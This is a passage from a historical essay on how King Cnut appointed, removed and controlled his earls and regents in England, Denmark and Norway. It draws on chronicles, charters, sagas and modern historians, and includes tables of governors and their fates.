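Confiscation could also explain part of the pattern. When a king exiled an earl, he could seize the earl's estates and give them to the successor, even if they did not permanently belong to the office. The best test would be an earl who moved to a new region without being disgraced. If his old estates passed to his successor, they probably belonged to the office. But Domesday Book mostly records who held an estate in 1066 and in 1086, so it rarely shows what happened at an earlier handover.

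Two of Blanchard's suggestions also fit the theory poorly. One is that kings probably found it harder to reclaim land from an ealdorman than from a reeve. The other is that kings may have chosen local men for remote regions because establishing an outsider took too much time and money. Establishing an outsider should have cost much less if every shire had estates reserved for the next earl.

An earl whose estates came mostly with his office was wealthy only while the king kept him in it, which made him less independent. Fleming has argued that the Godwine family held more land than King Edward. Baxter replies that Edward was comfortably the richest landholder in the kingdom and controlled far more of the nobles' land than the charters suggest. The theory that earls held most of their land with their office is persuasive for Edward's reign and plausible for Cnut's.

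### How an earl lost office

Kings could move an earl, take away his region, outlaw him or have him killed. They could also punish his family while leaving him in office.

| What the king did | Example | What we know of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the earl to another region | Edward moved Harold, Godwine's son, from East Anglia to Wessex in 1053 | Godwine had died, leaving Wessex vacant |
| Took away his region | Ælfgar, Leofric's son, lost East Anglia in 1052 | Edward had to restore Harold, its previous earl |
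| Outlawed him | Æthelred banished Leofsige of Essex in 1002 | Leofsige had killed a royal reeve |
| Had him killed | Cnut had Eadric of Mercia killed in 1017 | Later writers say that he feared betrayal, or was punishing it |
| Punished his family | Æthelred had the son of Ælfric of Hampshire blinded in 993 | The *Chronicle* gives none |

The clearest examples of the milder measures come from Edward's reign. The removals we can securely date to Cnut's reign are outlawries and killings. This may be partly because the *Chronicle*'s entries for his reign are brief and would probably have left out the loss of a shire or two.

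Punishing a son could weaken a family without removing the father. Ælfric's son was a royal reeve and might well have become an ealdorman. Ælfric stayed in office for another twenty-three years after his son was blinded, but no relative joined him in office. Cnut's treatment of Leofwine and his son Northman in 1017 looks similar, though we do not know whether he intended it as a warning to Leofwine.

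No record of a trial survives for any of the earls whom Cnut removed. The closest is the *Chronicle*'s report that Ealdorman Æthelweard was outlawed at a great council in Cirencester at Easter 1020. The kingdom's leading men were presumably there, but the entry gives no charge, defence or judgment. Only the date of Thorkell's outlawry is recorded. The law codes of the time did not specify grounds for removing an earl. King Ine had threatened to dismiss a negligent ealdorman three centuries earlier, but later codes did not repeat the threat.

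According to Blanchard, a king usually had to produce evidence before he could make a man forfeit his estates, especially if the king had a habit of seizing them. Æthelred's seizures in the 980s led to debates in his assemblies, and his charters of the 990s contain much longer justifications for forfeitures than earlier charters do. If an earl's estates came with his office, the king may not have had to justify taking them back, because he had only lent them.

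Whatever the custom was, a king could remove an earl only if he was strong enough to do it. Blanchard compares Eadric with Gerald, count of Bourges in France. King Charles the Bald decided to remove Gerald in 867, but does not seem to have managed it until 872. Eadric's hold on parts of Mercia may have forced Cnut to keep him as an earl at first. Cnut had him killed some months later, once he could safely do without him.

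## Did Cnut's governors stay loyal?

Most of Cnut's English earls seem to have stayed loyal, and no source proves that any of them rebelled. But Cnut removed three of them in his first five years. He also seems to have had a regent of Denmark killed, and he lost Norway when its leading men brought in another king. The claim that his deputies stayed loyal is much more accurate for England after about 1023 than for the rest of the empire.

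The table lists the thirteen cases with enough evidence to discuss. Svein and Ælfgifu count as one, since they governed together. Uhtred of Northumbria is left out because he may have died before Cnut had a kingdom to delegate, and his heirs at Bamburgh are left out because Cnut may never have appointed them.

| Governor | Region | Dates under Cnut | Tie to Cnut | End of office | Quality of evidence |
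|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eadric Streona | Mercia | 1017 | Changed sides to join him | Cnut had him killed in 1017 | Good for the killing, poor for the reason |
| Æthelweard | Uncertain | By 1019 to 1020 | None known | Cnut outlawed him at Easter 1020 | Good for the outlawry; no reason given |
| Thorkell the Tall | East Anglia, then Denmark | 1017–21, and from 1023 | Ally in the war of 1015–16 | Cnut outlawed him in 1021, then restored him; his end is unknown | Good for 1021; one manuscript for 1023 |
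| Leofwine | South-west midlands | 1016 to about 1023 | None; he was already in office | Unknown | Fair: charters |
| Eric | Northumbria | 1016 to about 1023 | Husband of Cnut's sister Gytha | Probably died in office | Good for the office, poor for its end |
| Eilaf (Eilifr) | Gloucestershire | 1018 to 1024 or later | Brother of Ulf | May have fled after Cnut died | Fair for the office, poor for the rest |
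| Hrani (Ranig) | Herefordshire | Probably from 1018 | None known | No known removal | Fair: charters and one lawsuit |
| Hakon | Probably Worcestershire, then Norway | By 1026, then 1028–29 | Son of Eric and Gytha, so Cnut's nephew | Died at sea | Good for the death; one late source for a quarrel |
| Godwine | Eastern Wessex, then all of it | 1018–35 | Owed his rise to Cnut | In office when Cnut died | Good |
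| Leofric | Mercia | By 1032 to 1035 | Son of Leofwine | In office when Cnut died | Good from 1032 |
| Siward | Southern Northumbria | By 1033 to 1035 | Owed his rise to Cnut | In office when Cnut died | Fair: charters |
| Ulf | Denmark | Mid-1020s | Husband of another of Cnut's sisters | Cnut had him killed | Late and contradictory |
| Svein and Ælfgifu | Norway | 1030–35 | Son and first wife | Norwegians drove them out | Good for the expulsion, late for the details |

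### The removals of 1017 to 1021

Medieval writers disagreed about why Cnut had Eadric killed. John of Worcester thought Cnut feared Eadric would betray him as he had betrayed Æthelred and Edmund. The *Encomium* presented the killing as punishment for Eadric's treachery to Edmund. William of Malmesbury described a quarrel in which Eadric boasted that, for Cnut's sake, he had deserted Edmund and then had him murdered. Roger of Wendover, writing in the thirteenth century, thought the quarrel began when Eadric learned that Cnut had taken Mercia from him.

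*Danish England* sets these versions side by side, and none of the four writers accuses Eadric of plotting against Cnut. The killing was therefore a pre-emptive strike, a punishment for what Eadric had done to other kings, or quite possibly both.

Cnut had three other nobles killed that year, including Leofwine's son Northman. John insisted that they had committed no crimes, whereas the *Encomium* claims that all the victims had been deceitful. Neither account is neutral, since John lived in Worcester, where Northman's family had been powerful, and the *Encomium* was written for Cnut's widow. If John was right, behaving well was not enough to keep an English noble safe in 1017.

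Æthelweard was outlawed soon after Cnut returned from his winter in Denmark. According to *Changing Thegns*, the king's return brought important changes among his officials. The timing suggests that something had gone wrong while Cnut was away, but no charge is recorded, so we cannot tell whether Æthelweard had rebelled, offended the king or merely worried him.

Thorkell's fall is harder to explain because Cnut had trusted him so much. In the letter of 1019–20, less than two years before he outlawed Thorkell, Cnut ordered him to make wrongdoers mend their ways. If Thorkell could not do this alone, the two of them were to combine their power to destroy the offenders or drive them out of the country.

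No source explains the breach. Parker suggests that Cnut may have distrusted Thorkell for the same reason he distrusted Eadric. Thorkell had led a Viking army against Æthelred, entered his service in 1012, defended London for him against Cnut's father, and then joined Cnut. Thorkell was also a famous commander, and Lavelle connects a Norse poem of the period, *Liðsmannaflokkr*, with rivalry between him and the young king. Cnut might therefore have had a motive for removing Thorkell, but none of this shows that Thorkell had done anything wrong.

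### The settlement with Thorkell in 1023

Two years later Cnut and Thorkell made peace. According to one manuscript of the *Chronicle*, Cnut put Denmark and one of his own sons in Thorkell's care, and took Thorkell's son back to England with him.

Frank Stenton, whose *Anglo-Saxon England* was long the standard history, thought it unlikely that an outlaw could have won such terms without an army. He thought Cnut sailed to the Isle of Wight in 1022 to protect the south coast from a raid by Thorkell. On this reading, outlawing Thorkell turned a governor into an armed enemy, and Cnut had to give him a kingdom to govern to win him back.

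Alistair Campbell's *The Scandinavian Supporters of Knútr* (1949), an appendix to his edition of the *Encomium*, offers a milder explanation. Campbell agrees that there was some crisis in 1022 but sees no need to connect it with Thorkell. Cnut may have outlawed Thorkell as "a salutary lesson for a powerful subject", then quickly restored him once he had learned it.

The terms slightly favour Stenton's view. A king who had simply forgiven a humbled servant would have had little reason to hand over a son. But placing a son with another man could also be a sign of trust, and according to the sagas, Thorkell was Cnut's own foster-father. The sagas are unreliable on such points, though *Changing Thegns* notes that one earlier historian thought they might be right about this one.

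It is also unclear which son Cnut handed over. Harthacnut, his only son by Emma, was still in England in June 1023. *Danish England* suggests that the boy was one of Ælfgifu's sons. Campbell rejects the idea that it was Ælfgifu's son Harold, and also the theory that the chronicler confused this agreement with Ulf's later appointment.

Thorkell then disappears from the record. Osbern of Canterbury, writing in the 1080s, claimed that the Danish chiefs drove him out and that a mob eventually killed him. William of Malmesbury shortened the story and had him killed the moment he landed, which leaves no time for the settlement of 1023. Campbell calls Osbern's account worthless. M. K. Lawson, a biographer of Cnut, wonders whether the king got rid of Thorkell for good, but says that we do not know.

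Thorkell's son Harald became an earl, and by the early 1040s he had married a close relative of the royal family, which would be odd for a traitor's son. But Cnut had kept Leofwine in office after killing Northman, so we can't infer much about one member of a family from the family's survival.

### When a name disappears from the charters

The main evidence for most of the other English earls is their names in charter witness lists. The historian Simon Keynes tabulated these for twenty-two earls across thirty-four charters in *Attestations of earls during the reigns of Cnut, Harald, and Harthacnut*. Eric appears eleven times, ranked between first and fifth, and Eilaf twelve times, ranked between second and seventh. Hrani and Hakon appear eight times each. Hakon ranks as high as second, but Hrani never ranks above third. Siward appears five times, once in a doubtful position.

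Thorkell's name disappears from the lists after 1019, Eric's and Leofwine's after 1023, and Eilaf's after 1024. Hakon's last firmly dated appearance is in 1026. By the 1030s, Godwine and Leofric, both English, usually held the first two places. A reader might conclude from these lists alone that Cnut purged his Scandinavian earls in the mid-1020s.

There are too few charters to support that conclusion. *Changing Thegns* counts no authentic royal charter from 1020 or 1021. Keynes's table has only two firmly dated charters from 1024 through 1031, one from 1024 and one from 1026. An earl who died naturally in 1027 would leave the same gap in the record as one whom Cnut banished in 1029. A loyal earl could also miss the king's assemblies because he was ill, busy in his own region or serving abroad.

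Eilaf's career shows how misleading a gap in the charters can be. He last witnessed one in 1024, but Welsh chroniclers report that he fled to "Germania" after Cnut's death in 1035. Campbell thinks the notice is early because it appears in the same words in two kinds of Welsh chronicle, and he points out that "Germania" often means Norway in these texts. If the notice is right, Eilaf lived for at least eleven years after his last surviving appearance as a witness, and fled only when Cnut was no longer there to protect him.

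William of Malmesbury thought that Eric disappeared because Cnut had banished him. Norse writers thought that he bled to death in England, either before or just after a pilgrimage to Rome. *Danish England* prefers the second account because the *Chronicle* would probably have mentioned the banishment of such an important man. This argument is reasonable, since the *Chronicle* reports the outlawries of 1020 and 1021, but the sparseness of its later entries weakens it.

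A name's presence in a charter can be misleading too. One charter places Thorkell at court in 1026, but Campbell calls it "a ridiculous forgery". Another charter from that year lists a man named Wrytsleof directly after Hakon, with the same Latin title. *Danish England* suggests he may have been a king of the Wends, a people of the southern Baltic, who had married one of Cnut's sisters. If so, he was a guest and never governed any part of England.

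### Ulf, Harthacnut and the Holy River

Ulf was the next known regent of Denmark. He had family ties to both sides of Cnut's government, since he had married the king's sister and his own sister had married Godwine. He left little trace in England. Keynes's table lists him as a witness to only two charters, both from about 1022 and both of doubtful authenticity.

Snorri gives the fullest account of Ulf's regency. Cnut went back to England and left Ulf in charge of Denmark and of Harthacnut, who was about eight. Ulf then told a Danish assembly that Cnut wanted them to make the boy their king. He said the Danes had complained of having no king at hand, and that the kings of Norway and Sweden were about to attack. He produced a letter with Cnut's seal. Emma had arranged for the letter and got hold of the seal without her husband's knowledge.

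Ulf had too few men to meet the attack when it came, so he waited in Jutland for Cnut. When Cnut arrived with a fleet, the Danes rallied to him. Harthacnut gave up his title, and his father, Cnut, forgave him. Cnut told Ulf to bring his ships and men and said they would discuss terms later.

In this version, Ulf used a forged letter to go beyond his commission, but he was responding to a real need for someone in Denmark who could act as king during an invasion. Cnut seems to have come to agree, because in 1028 he made Harthacnut king of Denmark himself. Thorarin Loftunga, a poet at his court, mentions the gift in a verse. Cnut's lasting objection was evidently to a deputy making that decision for him.

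Henry of Huntingdon tells a contrasting story about Godwine, who was with Cnut on a campaign against the Wends. Godwine led the English in a night attack without telling the king. At dawn Cnut found them gone and assumed they had fled or changed sides. He marched on the enemy camp, found only corpses and plunder, and from then on valued the English as highly as the Danes. Henry is the only source for this story, and he wrote more than a century after the supposed event, so it may be legend. Still, it shows how a king who could not see what his men were doing could mistake an unauthorized act of loyalty for desertion.

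The sources disagree about what Ulf did next. One manuscript of the *Chronicle* describes a battle at the Holy River in which "Ulf and Eilaf" fought Cnut with a large Swedish army and the Swedes held the battlefield. Saxo also places Ulf on the enemy side and says he arranged the alliance. In Snorri's account, Ulf sailed to rescue Cnut after the enemy broke a dam and flooded the harbour where Cnut's ships lay.

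The *Chronicle* dates the battle to 1025, and Snorri dates it to 1027. Stenton chose 1026, which *Danish England* also finds likely, because Cnut's letter of 1027 seems to describe the crisis as recent. In it, Cnut blames foreign peoples who had wanted to kill him and take his throne. He does not mention a treacherous regent, but he is unlikely to have wanted to tell his English subjects about one.

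Campbell thinks that "Eilaf" in the *Chronicle* is probably a copyist's mistake for Olaf, the king of Norway, because English scribes were used to writing the names Ulf and Eilaf together. Stenton took the entry at face value and believed that both brothers had joined the enemy. If Campbell is right, the case against Eilaf fails, but the entry still names Ulf.

Campbell also suggests why Snorri may have put Ulf on Cnut's side. Snorri knew two poems in praise of Cnut that described the campaign, and neither named any important enemy except the two kings. He could reasonably have guessed from this omission that Ulf had not fought against Cnut, and adjusted the story to match.

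Ulf probably fought against Cnut, because the *Chronicle* is the source closest to the event and Saxo agrees with it. But the entry gives Ulf no title, so it is also an inference that he was the regent.

Snorri and Saxo both report that Cnut had Ulf killed, though in different circumstances. In Snorri's version, the two men quarrelled over a game of chess at Roskilde, in Denmark, and Ulf brought up how he had saved the king at the Holy River. The next morning Cnut sent a man to kill Ulf. The man found him in a church and ran him through. Cnut then gave the church a large estate.

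In *Fagrskinna*, an older Norse history that Snorri used, Ulf accompanies Cnut's son Svein to Norway, so he would still have been alive in about 1030. In Snorri's account, Thorkell's son Harald goes instead. So we can be fairly confident that Cnut had Ulf killed, less confident about when, and hardly confident at all about the game of chess. Godwine, who was married to Ulf's sister, remained the leading earl, so Cnut apparently didn't hold the marriage against him.

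### How Cnut lost Norway

Hakon was a sensible choice for Norway. His father and uncle had ruled it under Danish overlordship, and according to Snorri he had been popular there as a young man. Thorarin's verse confirms that Cnut gave Norway to his sister's son.

Hakon governed Norway for about a year. John of Worcester reports that in November 1029 Cnut sent Hakon away from England on a pretended embassy, fearing that Hakon would kill him or take his kingdom. John adds that Hakon died at sea, though some said he was killed in Orkney. Snorri mentions no quarrel in his story of the lost ship, and says Hakon had come to England to prepare for his wedding.

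One manuscript of the *Chronicle* confirms Hakon's death at sea and calls him "the doughty earl", with no hint of disgrace. The evidence for his banishment therefore depends on John, who wrote about a century later. If John was right, Cnut was again acting pre-emptively, since John describes Cnut's fear but nothing that Hakon had done.

Hakon's death left Cnut with awkward promises to keep. According to Snorri, Cnut had won over the Norwegian chiefs with gifts and land, and had taken their sons and brothers as hostages. He had told one chief, Einar Tambaskelfer, that he would be the best candidate for the highest rank in Norway if no earls remained. He had also promised the earldom to Kalf Arnason, who led the army that killed Olaf Haraldsson at Stiklestad. Cnut passed over both men and sent his young son Svein, with Ælfgifu to govern for him.

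Snorri lists the new government's demands. Every Christmas each farm owed the king malt, butter and the leg of a three-year-old ox. Fishermen owed him five fish, and anyone sailing to Iceland paid a tax. Farmers had to construct the buildings on royal estates, and nobody could leave the country without permission. In court, the word of one Dane outweighed that of ten Norwegians. People resented all this, but at first they had no leader and Cnut still held their relatives hostage.

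In 1033 a man who claimed to be the son of an earlier Norwegian king landed with an army. Svein called out the chiefs to fight him, but Einar stayed at home and Kalf refused to serve. Svein won without them. The next year Einar and Kalf travelled to Novgorod, in what is now Russia, and offered the throne to Olaf's son Magnus, who was about ten. Magnus returned in 1035 with men from Sweden. Svein summoned the farmers of western Norway, but few would fight for him, and he fled to Denmark. Cnut had already lost Norway when he died that November.

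Snorri belonged to a tradition that honoured Olaf as a saint, so he had reason to make the Danes who replaced him look bad. He does quote verses by poets of the time, including one that praises Kalf for bringing Magnus home. But Campbell warns that these verses survive only as quotations in the sagas. A saga writer could attach an old poem to the wrong event. The list of taxes may therefore be exaggerated, but the expulsion itself is well established.

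Svein and Ælfgifu stayed loyal to Cnut, but they lost Norway while governing it for him. Cnut had paid local chiefs to abandon their previous king, and those chiefs abandoned his son Svein when Cnut failed to deliver what he had promised them.

### Counting the outcomes

| Outcome | Governors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cnut killed or outlawed him | Eadric, Æthelweard, Thorkell, Ulf | 4 |
| Cnut may have banished him | Eric, Hakon | 2 |
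| Subjects drove them out | Svein and Ælfgifu | 1 |
| No known removal, but may have fought against Cnut | Eilaf | 1 |
| No known breach with Cnut | Leofwine, Hrani, Godwine, Leofric, Siward | 5 |

On this count, Cnut removed between three and six of his thirteen governors. The lower figure leaves out Ulf, because the accounts of his killing are so late, and the higher one accepts the stories about Eric and Hakon. Four is the most likely number. The total number of governors is also uncertain, because Keynes's table includes another eleven earls whom the sources barely mention. Some of them may have been visitors, or may have become earls only after Cnut's death. If all eleven were loyal governors, Cnut removed about four out of twenty-four, but we have no good reason to assume that they were.

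Removal is also a poor measure of disloyalty. The only revolt we can be sure of is the one in Norway, and it was against the governors. Ulf is the strongest case of a governor who turned on Cnut. Thorkell may have done so after Cnut outlawed him, if Stenton was right about the fleet of 1022. The case against Eilaf may rest entirely on a spelling mistake. Eadric is the clearest case of a governor whom Cnut had killed to pre-empt betrayal. We cannot classify Æthelweard because we do not know what he did.

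So between zero and three governors rebelled, most likely one. The number might have been higher if Cnut had not killed Eadric in 1017, because Eadric might have gone on to betray him.

### Why was England calmer?

After 1023, the only report that Cnut removed an English earl is John's story about Hakon, who by then was governing Norway. Parker finds little evidence of any rebellion in England under Cnut and contrasts this with the Norman Conquest, after which revolts went on for more than a decade. During Cnut's reign in England, Denmark had a disputed regency and an invasion, and Norway changed hands three times.

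The sources probably make England look calmer than it was, but they cannot account for the whole contrast. The English annals for the reign are brief, while Norse writers composed long and dramatic histories about Olaf and his enemies. An English earl could have quarrelled with Cnut in 1027 without leaving any trace. A large revolt would have been harder to miss, especially for annalists who recorded the outlawry of a single ealdorman. The evidence for the Scandinavian troubles also does not come from the sagas alone, since the *Chronicle* records the battle at the Holy River and Olaf's return to Norway.

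Another explanation is that England's older institutions, its shires, courts and reeves, left an earl less room to build his own power. But earlier kings had the same system and still met resistance. Lavelle argues that every English king from 900 onwards faced opposition in his first decade and answered it with violence. Edgar ravaged Thanet, in Kent, in 969, and Æthelred attacked Rochester in 986. Lavelle finds no clear case of Cnut doing anything similar once he was king. The institutions may have been necessary for this calm, but they were not sufficient, since Æthelred had them too and lost his kingdom.

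How Cnut used the institutions may have mattered more. At Oxford in 1018 he accepted the laws of an earlier English king. Svein and Ælfgifu brought new laws to Norway, some modelled on Danish law, and gave Danes a privileged place in court. That would help explain why ordinary Norwegians refused to fight for Svein, but it does less to explain Ulf, a Dane who governed Danes.

Cnut also chose different kinds of men for Scandinavia and England. He gave Denmark and Norway to famous commanders and close relatives, who had followers and ambitions of their own. Ulf's son later became king of Denmark. In England, Cnut came to rely on men like Godwine, who owed him almost everything. Scandinavian birth was not the problem, since Hrani and Siward were Scandinavians too and gave no known trouble. The weakness of this explanation is that it relies on hindsight. Godwine looks like a good choice because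 he lasted, but Cnut had also chosen Thorkell, and had trusted him with more.

The evidence that the king's presence kept his governors loyal is mixed. Lavelle places Cnut mostly in southern England, often in the Thames valley, whereas the Danes and Norwegians usually dealt with a regent. Yet no English revolt is known from any of his long absences, including the year he conquered Norway. Parker suggests that his absences may even have helped him. His presence fits the timing of the removals better, since he outlawed both Æthelweard and Thorkell after returning to England.

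The last difference is that a discontented Dane or Norwegian could turn to a rival king or claimant. The kings of Norway and Sweden were ready to invade Denmark, and the Norwegians had first Olaf and then Magnus abroad. England had rival heirs too, but Cnut had dealt with most of them early. He had Edmund's brother Eadwig killed, and Edmund's sons ended up in Hungary. Emma's sons by Æthelred were in Normandy, where her brother was duke, and Cnut's marriage to her gave the duke a reason not to back them. Lavelle notes that a new duke, Robert, was more willing to help them from 1027, but no English earl is known to have supported them while Cnut lived.

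This seems the strongest of the explanations, because it accounts for Ulf and Kalf as well as the quiet in England. An earl with a grievance is much more dangerous when another king will receive him. But its effect is hard to separate from that of Cnut's choice of men. By about 1023 he had removed the most dangerous English earls, neutralized the rival heirs and begun to promote men who depended on him, all within a few years and in the kingdom where he spent most of his time.

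## What held an earl to the king's will from a distance?

Cnut could not watch his earls when he was in Denmark or Rome, so he relied on other officers to report to him, on written orders, and on the earls' wish to keep what he had given them. He inherited most of these controls from earlier kings, and the ones we have the best evidence for worked mainly when he was in England.

### Royal assemblies

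Earls had to travel to the king. According to Blanchard, kings between 950 and 1066 stayed mostly within the old borders of Wessex, rarely visited East Anglia or Northumbria, and made the leading men of distant regions come to them. Kings often held assemblies at Easter, but they probably called as many in response to events as they planned in advance. At these meetings the king heard disputes, issued laws, granted land and filled offices.

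An assembly brought an earl before Cnut, who could question him, hear what others said about him, and sentence him in front of the people who would have to enforce the sentence. Before he outlawed Æthelweard, Cnut may have used the council at Cirencester to find out what had happened while he was in Denmark.

Earls also had selfish reasons to attend court. Baxter argues that the king had so much land and office to give away that nobles had to be there to compete for them, though most of the evidence comes from Edward the Confessor's reign. They competed for standing too. Scribes normally listed earls by seniority, but late in Æthelred's reign Eadric Streona moved ahead of the longer-serving Leofwine, which showed everyone at court whom the king favoured.

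Assemblies were best at exposing an earl who had quarrelled with the king or his neighbours. They were much less useful against one who seldom came. The lords of Bamburgh rarely appear in the witness lists, and Godwine, ealdorman of Lindsey, appears in none and is known only because he died at Assandun.

An assembly's judgment could also fail for lack of force. In Æthelred's reign a Kentish landholder named Wulfbald seized a kinsman's estate and ignored repeated summonses. The king's councillors declared his lands forfeit, but he stayed on them until he died. His widow then killed his cousin and the cousin's fifteen companions. Blanchard suggests that the couple had enough armed followers to frighten or defeat the king's officers, and an earl would have had many more.

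### What Cnut's letters ordered

Cnut's two surviving letters to the English show what he wanted his officers to do while he was abroad. The table is based on the translations on danmarkshistorien.dk.

| Officers | Letter of 1019–20 | Letter of 1027 |
|---|---|---|
| Bishops | See that people pay what they owe to God; tell offenders how to make amends | Work with the reeves to have church dues paid before Cnut returns |
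| Earls | Help the bishops to uphold God's rights, the king's authority and the people's good | No separate order |
| Thorkell | Force offenders who defy the bishops to do right | Not mentioned |
| Councillors | No separate order | Agree to no injustice, whether from fear of the king or to please a powerful man |
| Reeves | Judge justly, with the bishop as witness, and show the mercy he thinks right | Use no unjust force against anyone, even to raise money for the king |

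Cnut ordered Thorkell to deal with offenders, but only if they refused to make amends as a bishop directed. The order covered offenders of high and low rank, so Thorkell could have used it against another earl. Cnut did not explain what the bishops should do if Thorkell was the offender.

In his letters of 1019–20 and 1027, Cnut threatened lower officers but not earls. He warned reeves in the first that they could lose his friendship, their property and their lives, and gave sheriffs and reeves a similar warning in the second. Blanchard suggests that kings may have avoided threatening great men in writing so that they could choose when to punish them. Cnut's outlawry of Earl Thorkell after the first letter would fit this explanation.

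In 1027 Cnut also told his officers to have the church dues fully paid by the time he returned, a result he could check. If any were unpaid, royal collectors would take them from whoever was at fault. The deadline was not very exact, because he planned to return early in the summer and two of the payments he listed fell due in August and November.

Cnut addressed both letters to the whole people, including the poorest free men. If officials read them aloud in the shire courts, as seems likely, anyone a reeve robbed would have known that the king had forbidden it. This might have discouraged petty extortion, but it would have done little to stop a conspiracy among the earls. Cnut also could not learn from the letters whether anyone had obeyed them.

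### Writs and seals

A writ let the king intervene in a shire without going there. Blanchard describes a case from Æthelred's reign in which two landholders, Wynflæd and Leofwine, were in dispute. The king sent his seal with Abbot Ælfhere of Bath to a shire meeting and, through him, ordered those present to reconcile the pair as justly as they could. The seal showed that the abbot had the king's authority, and local men carried out the order. The account names two bishops and an abbot at the meeting, but no ealdorman.

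Cnut could bypass an earl in the same way. In a writ on Electronic Sawyer, he greets a bishop, an abbot, a man called Æthelric and all his thegns in Kent. He orders that Archbishop Æthelnoth should owe no more from his lands than he owed before Æthelric became reeve, or has owed since. He adds that he will allow no injustice to the archbishop, whoever the reeve may be. If the Æthelric he greets is the reeve, as seems likely, Cnut was setting limits on an officer and that officer's successors in front of the whole shire.

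Other writs did apply to earls. In one, which Electronic Sawyer also prints, Cnut addressed the bishops, earls and reeves of every shire where Canterbury cathedral had land. He told them that the archbishop was to have the profits of certain serious offences, and that only the archbishop and his officers could take this money. Anyone who broke the order risked losing the king's friendship. A writ like this could stop an earl from quietly taking someone else's income, because the other officers in the shire had received the same instructions.

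But a written order was only useful if people obeyed it. In another writ on Electronic Sawyer, Cnut records that Archbishop Lyfing complained to him that the cathedral had less protection than it used to. When Cnut offered him a new charter, Lyfing replied that he already had plenty, "if only they availed anything". Cnut then laid the old charters on the altar, with Earl Thorkell among the witnesses. He evidently thought that a public ceremony would be more effective than another document.

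The king could also be misled. According to Lavelle, the young man in the Drayton dispute seems to have persuaded Cnut that the estate was free to give away, and he still had his letters after Cnut took the estate back. King Alfred had ordered the destruction of old versions of his will, but Cnut's new charter did not order the letters destroyed. It laid a curse on anyone who relied on them, but someone who saw only the letters might still have believed them. If Snorri's story about Emma and the forged order to the Danes is true, someone close to the king could also use his seal without permission.

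The surviving writs are mostly about church rights, because churches had good reason to keep writs that protected their property. They show that Cnut could bypass an earl and give orders directly to a shire, but not how he gave earls orders about war or government. Some of them, including the one for the priests of St Paul's, may not be genuine.

### Bishops and reeves

Bishops could tell the king things that an earl might have preferred to hide. Lyfing made his complaint in person. In a text in the Electronic Sawyer, Archbishop Wulfstan of York tells Cnut and Emma that he has carried out their instructions. The historian Pierre Chaplais thought this was probably a spoken declaration, which Archbishop Æthelnoth had written down for his own protection. Either way, Wulfstan reported to the king without going through an earl.

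Bishops were also unlikely to be covering up for relatives, because few senior clergy had family links to ealdormen, according to Blanchard. Among the bishops of Canterbury, Winchester and Worcester between about 950 and 1066, only two may have been closely related to an ealdorman or earl, though Cnut's archbishop Æthelnoth was one of the two. Cnut could also promote men he knew well, such as Ælfwine, a priest of his household who became bishop of Winchester in 1032.

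Reeves gave the king a permanent presence in the shires. They generally came from less important families than earls, and stayed in their own districts while earls were often at court. Blanchard suggests that kings may have given reeves more judicial duties because the earls' regions were growing. But reeves had to live alongside the earl, and some probably found it safer to please him. Cnut seems to have known this, since in 1027 he told reeves not to bend the law out of respect for any powerful man.

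Blanchard suggests, based on these overlapping duties, that earls, bishops and reeves may have checked one another. The law codes provide the best support for this. King Æthelstan, who reigned from 924 to 939, told bishops to collect fines from disobedient reeves, and Edgar told them to collect compensation from judges who knowingly gave false judgments. Cnut similarly ordered reeves to judge with bishops as witnesses.

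This is weak evidence for a check on earls, because in all three examples a bishop is supervising a reeve or a judge. The laws also show what kings wanted, and Blanchard herself wonders how a bishop could have collected a fine from a reeve who refused to pay. She also offers another explanation for the overlap, which is that if several officers had the same duty, someone would probably perform it.

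Actual cases give the theory little support. In 1051 Edward sent a bishop with soldiers to catch Earl Harold before he could sail into exile, but according to the *Chronicle* they "could not—or would not" do it. In the late tenth century, a reeve called Wulfstan of Dalham stopped Bishop Æthelwold of Winchester from getting a disputed estate, which the bishop obtained only after Wulfstan's death. One royal officer had certainly blocked another, but Wulfstan did it for his own profit, because the priest who held the estate had become his follower and promised to sell it to him.

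### Oaths and marriages

Oaths of loyalty bound an earl's followers as much as the earl. Baxter explains that all free men had to swear loyalty to the king, and this oath came before their duty to any other lord. An earl who rebelled would therefore be asking his men to break their word. A law of King Edmund, who died in 946, required free men to be as faithful to the king as a man should be to his lord, "loving what he loves and shunning what he shuns".

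Cnut probably took oaths like these, but his letter of 1019–20 is not direct evidence of it, because the oath he mentions there is the one sworn at Oxford to keep Edgar's laws. In the letter he reminds his subjects that, according to the bishops, anyone who breaks an oath must atone for it very deeply.

Cnut had learned not to rely on promises alone. English nobles gave hostages when they surrendered to his father in 1013, but most of them deserted Cnut the next year, and he had the hostages mutilated. Lavelle thinks the mutilations would have made people take their later agreements with Cnut seriously. Oaths could make a cautious man hesitate before joining a revolt, but they were little use against someone like Eadric, who had already changed sides more than once and might expect the winner to forgive him.

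Marriage into the king's wider family gave an earl a personal interest in the king's success. Godwine's wife, Gytha (not the Gytha who had married Eric), was the sister of Cnut's brother-in-law Ulf. Godwine's children were therefore first cousins of Cnut's nephews, though Godwine himself was not related to the king by blood. The date of the marriage is uncertain. Godwine was already an earl in 1018, according to *Changing Thegns*, so the marriage may have followed his promotion and been meant to bind him more closely to the royal family.

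This method could fail. Cnut probably had Ulf killed, even though Ulf was a closer relation than Godwine. Marriage could also bring the king new enemies. Cnut's first wife, Ælfgifu of Northampton, came from a powerful midland family, and in 1015 Eadric instigated the killing of two leading thegns connected with it, Sigeferth and Morcar. Lavelle suggests that their deaths may have helped bring Cnut back to England that year. Eadric later entered Cnut's service, and his part in the deaths of two men linked to the king by marriage may be another reason he did not survive for long.

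### Housecarls and ships

Earls commanded the shire levies, so Cnut needed soldiers who did not depend on the earls. His housecarls and the crews of his ships met this need, but how much the housecarls could do in his absence depends on what kind of force they were.

Campbell thought Cnut's housecarls were an arm of the state. If so, Cnut could have sent them into any shire on official business, and an earl would have had to take them into account even when the king was away. Hooper thought they were a private following, loyal to Cnut personally. In that case most of them probably travelled with him, while the earls had households of their own.

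Harthacnut used housecarls as tax collectors in 1041, a job they could have done either as state officials or as members of his household. Their modest landholdings are also consistent with either role, since both the state and a private lord could have paid them in money. Men without large estates had a strong reason to stay loyal to whoever paid them, and this matters more for the control of earls than whether we call housecarls officials or household men.

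Ships could bring the king home, protect the coast from exiles and carry troops to a rebellious region. But Cnut also needed them abroad, and they were no threat to an earl in England while they were in Denmark. Lavelle connects the large fleet Cnut kept with his quick response to his brother's death in Denmark in 1019.

No source describes Cnut using housecarls or ships to remove an English earl from office. In the *Encomium*'s account of Eadric's death, which *Danish England* quotes, Cnut tells Earl Eric to "Pay this man what we owe him", and Eric kills Eadric. The housecarls may have mattered mostly as a threat, and a threat that worked would leave little trace.

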